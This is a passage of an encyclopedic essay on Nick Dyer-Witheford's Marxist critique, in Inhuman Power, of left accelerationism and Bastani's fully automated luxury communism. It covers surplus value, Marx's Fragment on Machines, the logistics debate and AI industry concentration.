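# Nick Dyer-Witheford's critique of left accelerationism and fully automated luxury communism

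## The book, its authors and the Marxist terms it uses

Writers on the left disagree about what automation will do to capitalism. If machines can do most of the work that people now do for wages, people might stop needing employers, which would bring a society beyond capitalism within reach, or employers might stop needing people. Left accelerationists are betting on the first outcome. They want the left to take over and extend capitalism's most advanced technology, which an older left would have resisted. Nick Dyer-Witheford, who teaches media studies at the University of Western Ontario in Canada, fears the second outcome. In DigiLabour's interview *Dyer-Witheford* (2019), he warned people who hope AI will free humans from capital that the reverse may happen, and "capital becomes free from the human". "Capital" here means money invested to make more money, and also the firms and owners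 who invest it.

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff make the argument at book length in *Inhuman Power* (2019), a work of Marxist theory that also surveys the AI industry. It came out more than three years before ChatGPT. The first of its three main chapters, "Means of Cognition", describes AI as on its way to becoming infrastructure for the whole economy. "Automating the Social Factory" covers jobs, surveillance and the conflicts that AI already causes; the "social factory" is an older Marxist name for a society that capital organises well beyond the workplace. In "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", the authors ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, would count as a worker. The conclusion, "Communist AI", discusses what a different society might do with the technology.

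The book's title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1844 that "finally an inhuman power rules over everything". Marx was describing alienation, in which workers lose control over what they make, how they make it and how they deal with one another. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues see AI as the culmination of that process, the point where the market becomes autonomous. They call the present stage "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after "actually-existing socialism", the left's old phrase for the Soviet bloc. They allow that AI-capitalism could stall or implode, as the Soviet bloc did.

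The three authors do not agree on everything. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that his comments were a personal reading of a joint work and that his co-authors might stress other things. Years before the book, Kjøsen and Steinhoff had each tried to combine Marxism with transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome humans' biological limits. Dyer-Witheford leans instead towards an ecological politics of using less.

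### Hype, hope and vertigo

In their introduction, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues sort left-wing opinion on AI into two camps and join neither. According to Khreiche (2020) in *Book Review*, writers in one camp "minimize" AI by pointing to the many people still working inside supposedly automatic systems, cleaning data or watching over the software. The book's example is "The Automation Charade", a 2018 essay by the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor, who uses the word "fauxtomation" for human work that passes as the work of machines. In a long extract reprinted in e-flux's *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Taylor argues that automation has an "ideological function". Talk of robots taking jobs makes workers feel replaceable and hides the decisions of the employers who buy the robots. Khreiche reports that Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept this much but think the minimisers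 underrate what the technology can do.

The label fits Taylor loosely. Taylor grants that AI puts "a whole new range of jobs at risk", and demands collective ownership of the robots and a form of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. This is close to the programme of the other camp, the "maximisers": Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason, and Aaron Bastani. Bastani's "fully automated luxury communism" is a society in which automation and cheap energy make goods abundant and work largely optional. The maximisers think the left can detach modern technology from capitalism and use it for other ends.

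Against both camps, the authors propose an "abyssal" view, in which nobody can know where AI is heading and its possible uses "can, and should, instil political vertigo". Bozkurt (2023), in *Inhuman Power*, a review of the book, explains that this differs from a compromise because the authors reject an assumption both camps share. They think both assume too direct a link between technical progress and social change, so that a little progress means little change and a lot means socialism. The authors focus instead on class struggle and competition between firms, which determine what gets built and for whom. They also take seriously the right-wing accelerationist Nick Land, who treats the direction of capitalism and the direction of AI as the same.

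The forecasts attached to the book vary in confidence. In the opening pages, Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues say that the current phase may last far longer than enthusiasts expect. The publisher's description states much more confidently that AI, on its present course, will make humanity obsolete or turn it into a species of wage-earning transhumans, and that only communist revolution can prevent this. The cautious version is easier to defend because it requires only that the bad outcome is possible and that the optimists have neglected it. Srnicek, one of those optimists, called the book "fascinating and pioneering" in a blurb on the publisher's page.

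Minimising is still common on the left. In early 2026 Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collected passages from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all treating language models as machines that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, weeks before three leading companies released markedly stronger models. The article is a polemic, and its hand-picked quotations do not show how widespread the view is. It also names exceptions, chiefly politicians such as Bernie Sanders, who warns about AI because he takes its power seriously.

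The dismissal that Transformer documents is also a different argument from Taylor's. It comes from the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Taylor's point was about hidden workers and who gains from the hype, and one can accept it while thinking that the machines are very capable. Vora and Atanasoski (2026) continue Taylor's line of criticism in *AI's AURA*, applying it to the humanoid robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024 with help from remote human operators. Dyer-Witheford conceded in 2019 that the charge of hype held "a large part of truth" for the moment. He worried about the long run, and developments since then have supported that worry more than the forecast of a stall.

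### What the Marxist terms mean

Much of the dispute depends on Marx's account of where profit comes from. He argues that workers produce more value than they are paid in wages, and he calls the difference surplus value. In his example in *Capital Volume One*, a spinner adds three shillings of value to cotton in six hours, which equals a day's wage. But the spinner works twelve hours, and the employer keeps the three shillings added in the second six.

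The bakery also has an oven, which is fixed capital: machinery and other equipment that lasts through many rounds of production. What the owner spends on the baker's wages is variable capital. Marx called it variable because it grows in use, returning its own cost plus a surplus. Equipment does not grow in this way. A machine that costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days passes £1 a day into the price of the goods and never more than that. If $c$ is the value used up in materials and equipment, $v$ the wages and $s$ the surplus value, the product is worth

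$$c + v + s,$$

and only the workers' labour produces $s$.

Strictly, "fixed" and "variable" belong to different pairs. Fixed capital contrasts with circulating capital, such as flour, which each batch of bread uses up. Variable capital contrasts with constant capital, which includes both the oven and the flour. Spence points out in *Marx against Marx* that by the time of *Capital*, Marx considered the first distinction superficial and blamed earlier economists for confusing it with the second. In arguments about automation, though, "fixed" and "variable" are usually shorthand for machines and people.

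Employers still automate because machines raise output per hour. When machines make the goods workers live on cheaper, a smaller part of the day covers the wage and a larger part yields surplus. But if employers replaced all their workers, they would have no source of surplus value in Marx's theory. An optimist can conclude that full automation and capitalism cannot coexist for long, and the third chapter of *Inhuman Power* challenges that conclusion. According to Bozkurt, its authors reject Marx's assumption that only humans can create value, and they consider an AGI that stops being equipment and becomes a kind of worker, so that capital could keep its profits without human workers.

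General conditions of production are the shared infrastructure that all businesses in a period depend on. A bakery, for example, needs roads to bring its flour and a power station to run its oven, though it built neither. The owners of this infrastructure can charge for its use, and nineteenth-century railway owners made fortunes from it. Dyer-Witheford's examples in DigiLabour range from the roads, canals and sailing ships of merchant capitalism to the railways and electricity of industrial capitalism. He thinks AI may become another such condition, and quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's ambition to make it "the new electricity".

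### The Fragment on Machines

Both sides in the dispute can quote Marx, often from the same twenty pages. He wrote them in February 1858, in the private notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. They are known as the "Fragment on Machines", a title Spence traces to Renato Solmi, who translated the passage for the Italian journal *Quaderni Rossi* in 1964.

In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx starts from the difference between a tool and an automatic system of machinery. A worker uses a tool with his own skill, but in the automatic factory the skill belongs to the machine, and the worker watches over it and prevents interruptions. He does not have the scientific knowledge built into the machinery, which acts on him "as an alien power". What society has learned over generations becomes a property of fixed capital. The machine does not reduce his work either, because employers install it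 only where it lets them take a larger part of his time. The most advanced machinery therefore makes people work longer than they did with the crudest tools. Someone who read only these pages would take the Fragment for an account of domination.

A few pages later, Marx argues that the same development starts to undermine capital. As industry advances, wealth depends less on hours worked and more on science and its application, which he calls the "general intellect", a phrase he uses only once and in English. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, links the phrase to the British campaign for mass education in the 1820s. Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it pushes labour time towards a minimum while still using it as the only measure of wealth. Eventually this measure fails and production for exchange breaks down. The workers take over their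 own surplus labour, and the hours that machinery has saved become free time for everyone.

Marx observes that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He adds that it does not follow that capitalist ownership is the best social arrangement for using machines. This is about the strongest support Marx offers for repurposing technology. But his point is about machinery in general, and it does not settle whether a particular machine designed to control workers would serve them well under new owners.

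Spence thinks the Fragment can support very little. He reads it as a thought experiment in which Marx pushed the idea of fixed capital to its limit, leaving out competition, the sale of goods and any actual industry. Its workers have no organisations or politics, and the crisis happens automatically. Marx never developed the argument afterwards. This weakens the hopeful reading more than the dark one, because when Marx returned to machinery in *Capital*, he dropped the automatic collapse but wrote at length, now with evidence from English factories, about how machinery strips workers of their skills and pushes them aside. He still expected workers to come to power, but through political struggle that built on gains such as the Factory Acts.

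### From *Cyber-Marx* to *Inhuman Power*

Dyer-Witheford was once a hopeful reader of Marx's "Fragment on Machines". In *Cyber-Marx* (1999), he argued that the networks capital depended on also let scattered groups of resisters find one another and combine. He wrote within autonomist Marxism, a tradition that began in 1960s Italy and puts workers' own struggles at the centre of its analysis. On his university web page, he explained that he and other autonomists disagreed with the Fragment because they thought the fate of high-tech capitalism would depend less on machinery (fixed capital) than on the people needed to create and run it (variable capital). He also listed measures that would strain the system from within. Aufheben's *Cyber-Marx!* (2007), a hostile review by a British communist journal, picks out a guaranteed income among them and complains that the whole transition looks "remarkably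 smooth".

Dyer-Witheford was less optimistic by the time of *Cyber-Proletariat* (2015), and Mueller asked him why in an interview of the same name. Part of his answer concerned the tactics of the 2011 revolts, in which protesters had organised through phones and social media. Some of their movements collapsed as fast as they had grown, and Edward Snowden's leaks then showed how closely the authorities could watch activists on the same networks. The larger reason was that, over forty years, computers and automation had divided the working class between a rising professional layer and a mass of insecure, low-paid workers spread across the world's supply chains. This made workers much harder to unite, which was a problem for a theory that relied on their power over the technology.

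In 2015 Dyer-Witheford still agreed with the accelerationists that automation could free up a great deal of time. But he objected that they skipped over how this possibility would become reality. He called that transition a "river of fire", a phrase he took from William Morris, meaning a long social crisis whose course would shape its outcome.

In 2019 Dyer-Witheford went further and questioned the technology itself. He told DigiLabour that the early Italian autonomists had seen machinery as a weapon for managers. Their successors, the post-operaismo writers, replaced that suspicion with an "upbeat insistence" that people could take back computers and networks for their own use. He had helped to spread this view, "so a certain amount of auto-critique is in order!" Ownership had changed since the 1990s, as Google, Amazon and Facebook consolidated their hold and gathered the data that made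 the recent advances in machine learning possible.

That is a good reason to doubt that AI will serve anyone else while such firms own it, but a weaker reason to think that it never could. In the same interview, Dyer-Witheford allowed for liberating uses of AI "trained, developed and delimited" under a communist order. Twenty years earlier, in a passage of *Cyber-Marx* that Aufheben quotes, he had himself objected to the gloomier Marxists of the day that the more completely they proved technology to be capital's instrument, the harder it became to propose any credible alternative.

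## The left accelerationist case for taking over automation

Srnicek and Williams began with a complaint close to Dyer-Witheford's in 1999, that the radical left criticised capitalism well but had no alternative to it. In *Speed Trials* (2015), a conversation with the curator Mohammad Salemy, Williams recalled that the famous speakers at a 2009 London conference on the idea of communism had no strategy for making use of capitalism's worst crisis in seventy years. Srnicek had been through student occupations and Occupy London, an offshoot of Occupy Wall Street. He said that huge numbers of people had mobilised and "nothing changed in the end".

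### Capitalism as a brake on technology

Their first answer was *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which the website Critical Legal Thinking published in May 2013. Its main claim comes from Marx, who thought capitalism develops technology faster than any earlier system but eventually holds it back. Srnicek and Williams pointed to companies fighting over patents and reissuing the same gadgets with small improvements. They also wrote that work had spread into the rest of life, although the economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that people would one day work three hours a day.

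Srnicek gave Salemy a more concrete example. Solar and wind power were quickly getting cheaper, but energy companies owed much of their stock-market value to fossil fuels that they could not burn without causing serious climate change. The companies therefore had a strong reason to hold back the better technology. Srnicek acknowledged that the same risk also gave them a reason to invest in renewables as insurance.

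The manifesto's other main claim is that the left can use what capitalism has built. Srnicek and Williams wrote that the "material platform of neoliberalism", meaning the production, finance and logistics systems developed under the free-market politics of recent decades, "does not need to be destroyed", and they wanted to repurpose it. They argued that nobody knows what these systems could do, because companies have developed them only for profit, and that features that look useless now might prove important. They called this a wager, which is a fair description because they had little evidence for it. Their best precedent was Project Cybersyn, an attempt by Chile's socialist government in the early 1970s to coordinate state industry by computer. They conceded that it failed and blamed the political and technical limits of the time. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues dispute the wager itself.

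Srnicek and Williams wanted technology to develop faster because they thought the left needed it to win social conflicts. They denied being techno-utopians, who expect faster development to make those conflicts go away.

The strong form of the argument that capitalism holds back technology has not aged well. Srnicek told Gureev (2018) in October 2017, for *Beyond Endless Winter*, that capitalism could no longer develop production "in any significant sense", and cited slowing growth, productivity and patenting since the 1970s. He thought backpropagation, the method that trains a neural network by correcting its errors, was yielding dwindling results and that another "AI winter" was quite possible. No winter came, and private companies took the same method much further. The manifesto also makes a weaker claim, that capitalism directs technology towards "needlessly narrow ends", which rapid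 progress does not refute. But this claim gives the left less reason to think capitalism may be near its end, because a system can carry on for a long time while innovating for bad purposes.

### The four demands

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" and set out a political programme. They began by attacking "folk politics", their name for the left's preference for local, immediate and small-scale action. Occupy's assemblies, for example, gave people a voice and a sense of solidarity, but the movement had no way to reach the institutions it opposed.

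The charge offended many activists, and Srnicek and Williams qualified it in *Reinventing the Future* (2015), their reply to a symposium on the blog The Disorder of Things. They thought local action was a necessary start, but that too many movements had mistaken it for all that was needed. The Black Panthers, for example, ran local food, health and education programmes, which the Panthers described as "survival pending revolution". Srnicek and Williams did not count these programmes as folk politics because they served a larger strategy.

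Srnicek and Williams say the centre of their book is the chapter on surplus populations, the people whom capitalism no longer needs as wage workers. None of the critics in the symposium discussed it. Carrigan (2016), in *The future of labour in digital capitalism*, quotes some of the forecasts. They predict that work in rich countries will become less secure and that recoveries from recession will bring back fewer jobs. They also predict that slums will keep growing as machines take over low-skilled services and poorer countries lose their industry too early. In their reply, Srnicek and Williams described three bad versions of a world without work. Rich countries might keep the benefits behind closed borders, automation might run on fossil fuels and wreck the climate, or men might gain free time while women kept the housework. They expected some mixture of these if nothing changed. Calling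 them optimists is therefore a little misleading, because although they are hopeful about what politics could do with automation, they are nearly as pessimistic as Dyer-Witheford about where it leads by default.

Against this they made four demands:

- full automation of as much work as possible
- a shorter working week
- a basic income for everyone
- a weaker work ethic

Srnicek and Williams meant their demands to reinforce one another through the price of labour. They argue that automation has partly stalled because so many people will work for very little. If an hour of cleaning costs an employer £10 in wages and would cost £12 by machine, the employer keeps the cleaner. If a basic income then lets cleaners refuse bad jobs and the wage rises to £13, the machine becomes cheaper, and the cleaner who loses the job still has something to live on. A shorter week shares out the remaining work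 and makes labour scarcer, which pushes wages up further. They also want to weaken the work ethic, because people who believe that income must be earned by working are unlikely to vote for the other demands.

Each demand is much weaker alone. Automation without a basic income would leave the people it displaces unemployed and with no income. In *Speed Trials*, Srnicek called basic income a "bootstrapping mechanism" because workers who can afford to turn down work can more easily win the next concession. But he did not want governments to introduce it immediately because he thought the right would use it to replace public services.

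Srnicek and Williams expected that winning the demands would take decades. Their model was the Mont Pelerin Society, a circle of free-market thinkers who built think tanks and trained allies after the Second World War, and who had policies ready when the crises of the 1970s came. They wanted the left to do the same and make a world with less work seem like common sense. They called this a struggle for hegemony, a term for leading a society mainly through its consent. As groundwork, the manifesto had already called for new institutions to develop ideas, reform of the media, and an alliance of the many kinds of insecure workers who do not yet see themselves as one class. It also urged the left to think harder about money.

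Even complete success would leave capitalism in place. In their reply, Srnicek and Williams conceded that a left-wing post-work society would still have markets, private property and accumulation. But people would live better and have more power to go further.

### What the early critics said

The political theorists Aggie Hirst and Tom Houseman made the most damaging criticism in the symposium. In *Pyrrhic Victories*, they observed that full automation is by the book's own admission out of reach, so people will get only more partial automation under capitalism. They argued that the distant goal makes every step towards it look progressive, including steps that hurt workers, and encourages those most at risk to celebrate. They also thought the programme depended on national governments, and that a country adopting it would lose investment or push its worst jobs onto poorer countries.

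Srnicek and Williams replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of cheap labour. They argued that employers will not automate the worst jobs until the people doing them become expensive, so demanding full automation also means demanding higher wages worldwide and an end to extreme exploitation. They admitted that they had said far too little about ecology, but argued that shorter hours would help, citing an estimate that the United States would use 20 percent less energy if it adopted European working hours. They accepted that their strategy covered only the West, and said that two white Western men should not tell everyone else how to proceed.

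This answers the charge of indifference. It does less well against the worry about partial automation, because employers weigh wages against the cost of machines, and that cost can fall. In the cleaning example, the employer would also choose the machine if its cost fell from £12 to £8 while the wage stayed at £10. The cleaner would then lose the job without first gaining any power. Williams came close to saying this when he told Salemy that the question for any part of the world was when a robot or algorithm would become cheaper than the worker. *Inventing the Future* describes automation that follows from workers gaining power, but cheap and capable AI lets employers automate without that happening, which is what Dyer-Witheford fears.

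### Bastani and artificial scarcity

Aaron Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing British outlet Novara Media, begins his argument with prices. *From scarcity to abundance and beyond*, in Society and Space, summarises his account of three great disruptions in human history. The first was farming, and the second came with the steam engine and fossil fuels. The third, now under way, is the spread of computing, which Bastani thinks will end scarcity as the basis of economic life.

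Information costs almost nothing to copy. According to Exeposé (2019), Bastani thinks it is replacing land and labour as the main ingredient of production, which makes other goods cheaper too. In his account, machine learning lowers the cost of labour, and solar panels and batteries lower the cost of energy. Meat grown from cells, gene editing and eventually asteroid mining do the same for food, medicine and raw materials. He calls the result "extreme supply".

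Extreme supply is a problem for capitalism because firms need scarcity to make a profit. Suppose a drug costs £100 million to develop and £1 a dose to make. Competition would push the price towards £1, and the developer would never get its money back. A patent keeps the price up, but also keeps the drug from people who could have had it for £1. This kind of scarcity is artificial because the means to supply everyone exist and the market still rations them. This is why Bastani insists that his book is about "a present that goes unacknowledged" and not about the future, in a passage quoted in Radical Philosophy's *Fully automated luxury barbarism*.

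Bastani does not expect cheap technology to bring communism by itself. In a passage that Ghodsee reproduces in *Summer Reading*, he writes that Marx thought moving beyond capitalism required class struggle and working-class political power as well as new technologies and ideas. His programme relies on universal basic services, the free public provision of essentials such as housing, transport and health care. As the cost of providing these falls, the public would benefit rather than the owners. Bastani also thinks that capitalism faces pressures it cannot manage. Theory, Culture & Society's *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* lists five: climate change, scarce resources, ageing populations, growing poverty and automation.

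The argument weakens when it extends from information to everything else. The design of a battery may cost nothing to copy, but every battery needs its own lithium. New Politics quotes Bastani predicting "the end of energy scarcity altogether" but also reports his warning that the switch to renewables will soon strain supplies of nickel, copper, lithium and other minerals. His solution is to mine asteroids, so a central part of the case depends on an industry that does not yet exist. The argument is much stronger for medicines, software and media, where copying is cheap and the law restricts it.

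Bastani's book came out on 11 June 2019, according to *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* on Kris Yotam's wiki. *Inhuman Power* appeared the same year, so Dyer-Witheford and colleagues were most likely responding to his earlier journalism and interviews. *The Guardian* had quoted him on luxury communism years before, and in April 2018 QQ and Harman's *The Poverty of Luxury Communism* attacked a Novara article from the previous November for trusting the state too much. Criticism of the slogan from that period does not automatically apply to the book's longer argument about costs.

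### The optimists on AI since 2025

Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (Polity, October 2025) is mostly about who controls AI. Cerkez (2026) explains in *AI interregnum* that Srnicek divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia has up to 92 percent of the market for the graphics processors that AI runs on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold about 64 percent of the cloud market. The upper layers are more crowded, with as many as 96 organisations releasing models in 2023. But the large firms can control smaller ones without buying them, for example by funding them or hiring away their staff. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023.

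This makes repurposing look harder than it did in 2013. A movement or government that obtained a good model would still have to run it on chips and in data centres owned by others. Srnicek does not conclude that the contest is over. According to a review in Public Seminar (2026), he finds divisions among the owners. Nvidia wants to sell its chips widely, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to limit foreign access to them. Srnicek treats the alliance between technology companies and the American state as fragile, and the present as an interval before something more settled. He expects work to remain, but with more surveillance, more insecurity and harsher exploitation unless politics changes, according to the description of his interview on Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*.

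Williams defended the old book in Typesetter's *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed* (2026). He said that events had confirmed its view of AI as a world-changing technology, and that it had never promised that technology alone would reduce work. He conceded that the book had left out the environmental crisis, largely for reasons of space, and that it should have put "significantly more emphasis on the problem of capital itself". The second concession brings him much closer to his Marxist critics. Srnicek also made a friendly gesture by writing a blurb for *Inhuman Power*. The blurb does not commit him to the book's conclusions, but he evidently did not see the book as an attack.

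Bastani seems to have changed his position least. He debated the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan in London in 2025. In *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, Istvan (2025) says Bastani wants to dismantle capitalism now and build an economy on shared services. Istvan shares much of Bastani's forecast but would keep capitalism until automation is further along. This summary of Bastani's view comes from an opponent, though it matches Bastani's book.

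Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term "accelerationism", thinks the movement is finished, at least on the left. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he writes that its left wing "now takes more sober and restrained forms", while the name survives among violent far-right groups and technology enthusiasts who want AI free of regulation. He blames the left accelerationists' failure to think critically about technology. He says they were right to object to the left's fear of it, but largely just reversed that fear. Srnicek had abandoned the word by 2017, when he told Gureev it had become "useless" because it could mean anything to anyone. The programme has lasted better than the name. In *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), Spencer still treats *Inventing the Future* as a leading statement of the case for a society beyond paid work.

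## Why Inhuman Power says capitalist AI cannot simply be taken over

Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors agree with Srnicek and Williams that automation will hurt most workers unless politics changes. They disagree about whether a left that won power could use the machines. *Inhuman Power* raises doubts about how companies design AI, who owns it and whether capital will always need human workers. In 2015 Dyer-Witheford had also questioned how anyone would get from capitalist automation to a better society.

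### Purposes designed into the machine

*Inhuman Power* says in its conclusion, in a passage Khreiche quotes, that only capitalism has "a systematic imperative to recruit labor, replace it with machines, accelerate markets". If companies develop AI to meet that imperative, new owners may find that it works well for that purpose and badly for others. For example, a warehouse's software might time every worker and set tomorrow's targets by today's fastest. A cooperative that took over the warehouse would have little use for those targets, but it would still want the part of the program that records where the stock is. The dispute is about how much of modern technology would remain useful after such a takeover.

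Research on factories and offices supports the objection up to a point. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) start from Marx and from Harry Braverman, who argued in the 1970s that managers split skilled jobs into small steps and kept the planning for themselves. Richard Edwards later described "technical control", in which machinery sets the pace of work instead of supervisors. Office software exerted similar control by tracking keystrokes. But Qin and Cheon think designers could build systems that restore workers' skills and let them plan the work they do.

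*Inhuman Power* approaches the question through an earlier debate about shipping. In 2011 the philosopher Alberto Toscano asked whether a different society could use container ports and Walmart's distribution network, which many radicals only wanted to block. That November about 20,000 people blockaded the port of Oakland, California, after the local Occupy movement called a general strike. The communist writer Jasper Bernes replied to Toscano, taking the blockade as his starting point.

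Bernes (2013) argued that companies built modern logistics mainly to reach the cheapest workers. Suppose sewing a shirt costs £10 in wages in Britain and £2 in Bangladesh, and shipping it costs £1. If the wages were £10 in both countries, nobody would have a reason to ship the shirt, and much of the port, the fleet and the tracking software would be useless. Workers who took over the system would be running something "constitutively hostile to them and their needs".

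He also argued that nobody can take over logistics piece by piece, like a set of tools, because it is a network. A revolution would probably begin in one region, and its factories would still need parts from capitalist countries and have to export goods to pay for them. Bernes thought this pressure had damaged the revolutions in Russia and Spain, where the new authorities forced workers to meet production targets. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned review of *Inhuman Power*, he likewise criticizes left accelerationists for sorting technologies into good ones, such as antibiotics, and bad ones, such as nuclear weapons, as if each stood alone.

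Toscano answered in Viewpoint Magazine's *Lineaments of the Logistical State* (2014) that he had never called everything reusable. Many parts of the system, perhaps most, might not be, and only practice and politics could settle which. He also doubted that logistics was worse than the factory, because people had once expected the assembly line to destroy workers' bargaining power, and it had not turned out so simply. He did not think each person must understand a whole system before people can control it together.

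Their views were closer than they sounded. Bernes conceded in a note that Marxists cannot declare all technology "inherently capitalist" and have to examine what each technology allows. Both expected a socialist economy to need smaller ships. They still differed over the burden of proof, because Bernes wanted evidence that a technology had other uses before the left relied on it. Srnicek and Williams's wager does not meet this reasonable demand.

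The unsigned review places *Inhuman Power* between taking over AI and refusing it. The book rejects both accelerationist enthusiasm and machine-breaking, and draws on the Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri, who thought that ending capitalism would mean completely reorganising its technology. AI may be easier to detach than a port, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it elsewhere and retrain it for other work. But the chips it runs on come from the kind of worldwide supply chain that Bernes described.

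Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, applies the design objection to language models in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. He thinks socialists too often treat technology as neutral equipment that better institutions could use better. He cites the historian David Noble, who found that employers chose the ways to automate that moved knowledge from workers to managers, even when other ways were more efficient. Similarly, companies trained language models on cheaply scraped text, tuned them to sound plausible and gave them a chat window that encourages users to grow attached to them. Morozov doubts that democratic committees could correct this by setting better goals, because using the models is already changing what people value in writing, teaching and intimacy.

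Morozov does not want the left to refuse AI. Following the philosopher Bolívar Echeverría, he thinks any technology could develop in many directions, and that the left can still pursue those capitalism neglected. A city might run an open model trained on public documents and use it in schools and clinics under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. This is a better answer to Bernes than the accelerationist manifesto gave, because Morozov proposes to find out by experiment what the technology allows. But large-scale experiments need computing power, and a few companies own most of it.

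### Renting the means of cognition

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues use the term "means of cognition", modeled on Marx's means of communication and transport, for AI that supplies perception and reasoning to the whole economy, as the grid supplies electricity. A bakery's bank and suppliers, for example, would assume that it used AI, as they now assume that it has a telephone, so the bakery would no longer decide whether to buy it.

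The authors expect this infrastructure to have few owners, because the largest platforms already have the data and the money. IBM had an AI system, Watson, but no search engine or social network to supply it with data, so it had to buy smaller companies to get medical records. In 2018 it laid off many of the staff in its health division, although the authors allow that Watson's troubles may have had other causes. Google could afford $650 million for DeepMind, a laboratory with 50 employees. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that such firms want to sell, mostly through the cloud, abilities that other businesses "cannot do without on a day to day basis".

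*Inhuman Power* argues that even open-source software serves the companies that give it away. When a company publishes a free AI toolkit, outside programmers learn to use it, improve it without pay and bring more users to the company's platform. The company can also hire the best of these programmers. Khreiche gives the example of Microsoft, which once fought to protect its software licences and later bought GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

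Spending since 2019 supports the claim about concentration. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, including data centres, energy and long leases. That is far more than any city or cooperative could spend.

It may not have to, because it can download a capable model for free. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a congressional report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The account of open source in *Inhuman Power* fits this case badly. A free Chinese model can take customers from the largest American AI developers, although those customers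 may still rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft to run it.

Free models do less damage to the larger claim in *Inhuman Power*, that AI could become a general condition of production. A road is such a condition whether or not anyone charges a toll. If delivery companies come to depend on free models, AI will have become infrastructure for capital without enriching the firms Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors had in mind.

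Dyer-Witheford has since become more open to the idea of reusing capitalist AI. *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, his 2025 book with Alessandra Mularoni, considers the possibility that AI companies have "no moat", meaning nothing to keep competitors out. If so, protesters might use AI against the technology industry, as they have often done with its networks. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni find this "by no means reassuring", because fascist movements are also well placed to use open models. They expect opponents of capitalism to go on relying mainly on strikes, pickets and blockades.

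### Profit without people

According to Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, AI developers aim to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". Marx's theory seems to limit that independence, because only workers produce surplus value. He defined the rate of profit as surplus value divided by the total capital that the owner lays out:

$$\text{rate of profit} = \frac{s}{c + v}$$

As before, $c$ is machinery and materials, $v$ is wages and $s$ is surplus value. In each illustrative case below, the owner invests 100, and the workers produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages.

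| Machinery | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Owners as a group lose by this, but each has a reason to automate. The first company to automate makes its goods more cheaply, sells them at the old price and earns extra profit until its competitors catch up. Owners can also slow the fall in the profit rate. With machinery at 95 and wages at 5, they could restore the 20 percent rate by getting a surplus of 20 out of the remaining workers. If machinery cost 20 instead of 95, a surplus of 5 on a total of 25 would also give a rate of 20 percent. Neither remedy works without workers, because the surplus is then zero.

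Optimists can therefore expect full automation to end capitalism. *Inhuman Power* replies that the worker might not have to be human. Marx thought that only people work in the full sense, because they plan what they make and can turn to almost any task. *Inhuman Power* answers that animals are more intelligent than Marx supposed, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made moves that people would have called creative in a human player.

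They do not conclude that every clever machine creates value. By the account in *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an AGI would have to meet several conditions before it counted as a wage worker:

- It would need general intelligence, so that it could handle tasks and settings that nobody had programmed it for.
- It would have to sell its capacity to work as a legal person.
- It would have to buy its own electricity and computing power, so that it needed a wage.
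- It would have to compete for work with humans and other AGIs, and keep its software up to date to do so.

An AGI that a company bought would remain fixed capital, however intelligent it was. If an AGI instead earned a wage of 20, spent it on electricity and computing power, and added 40 in value, an employer with machinery worth 80 would make a 20 percent profit, as in the first row of the table, without employing any humans.

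This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks full automation must end capitalism, but it is less convincing as a forecast. A company that owns an AGI keeps everything the AGI produces, so it has no obvious reason to free the machine and start paying it. New laws or resistance by the machines would probably have to force the change.

The standard Marxist objection is that a machine cannot create value. Ian Wright, in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), quotes Marx's description of labour as "the universal value-creating element". Marxists usually explain this by saying that value is a relation between people, who depend on one another's work and compare it through the market. On this view, a machine, like an ox, takes no part in that relation. Marxists do not all agree on the explanation, and Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial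 Intelligence* (2023) accuses Wright of misrepresenting Marx in an argument about "causal powers".

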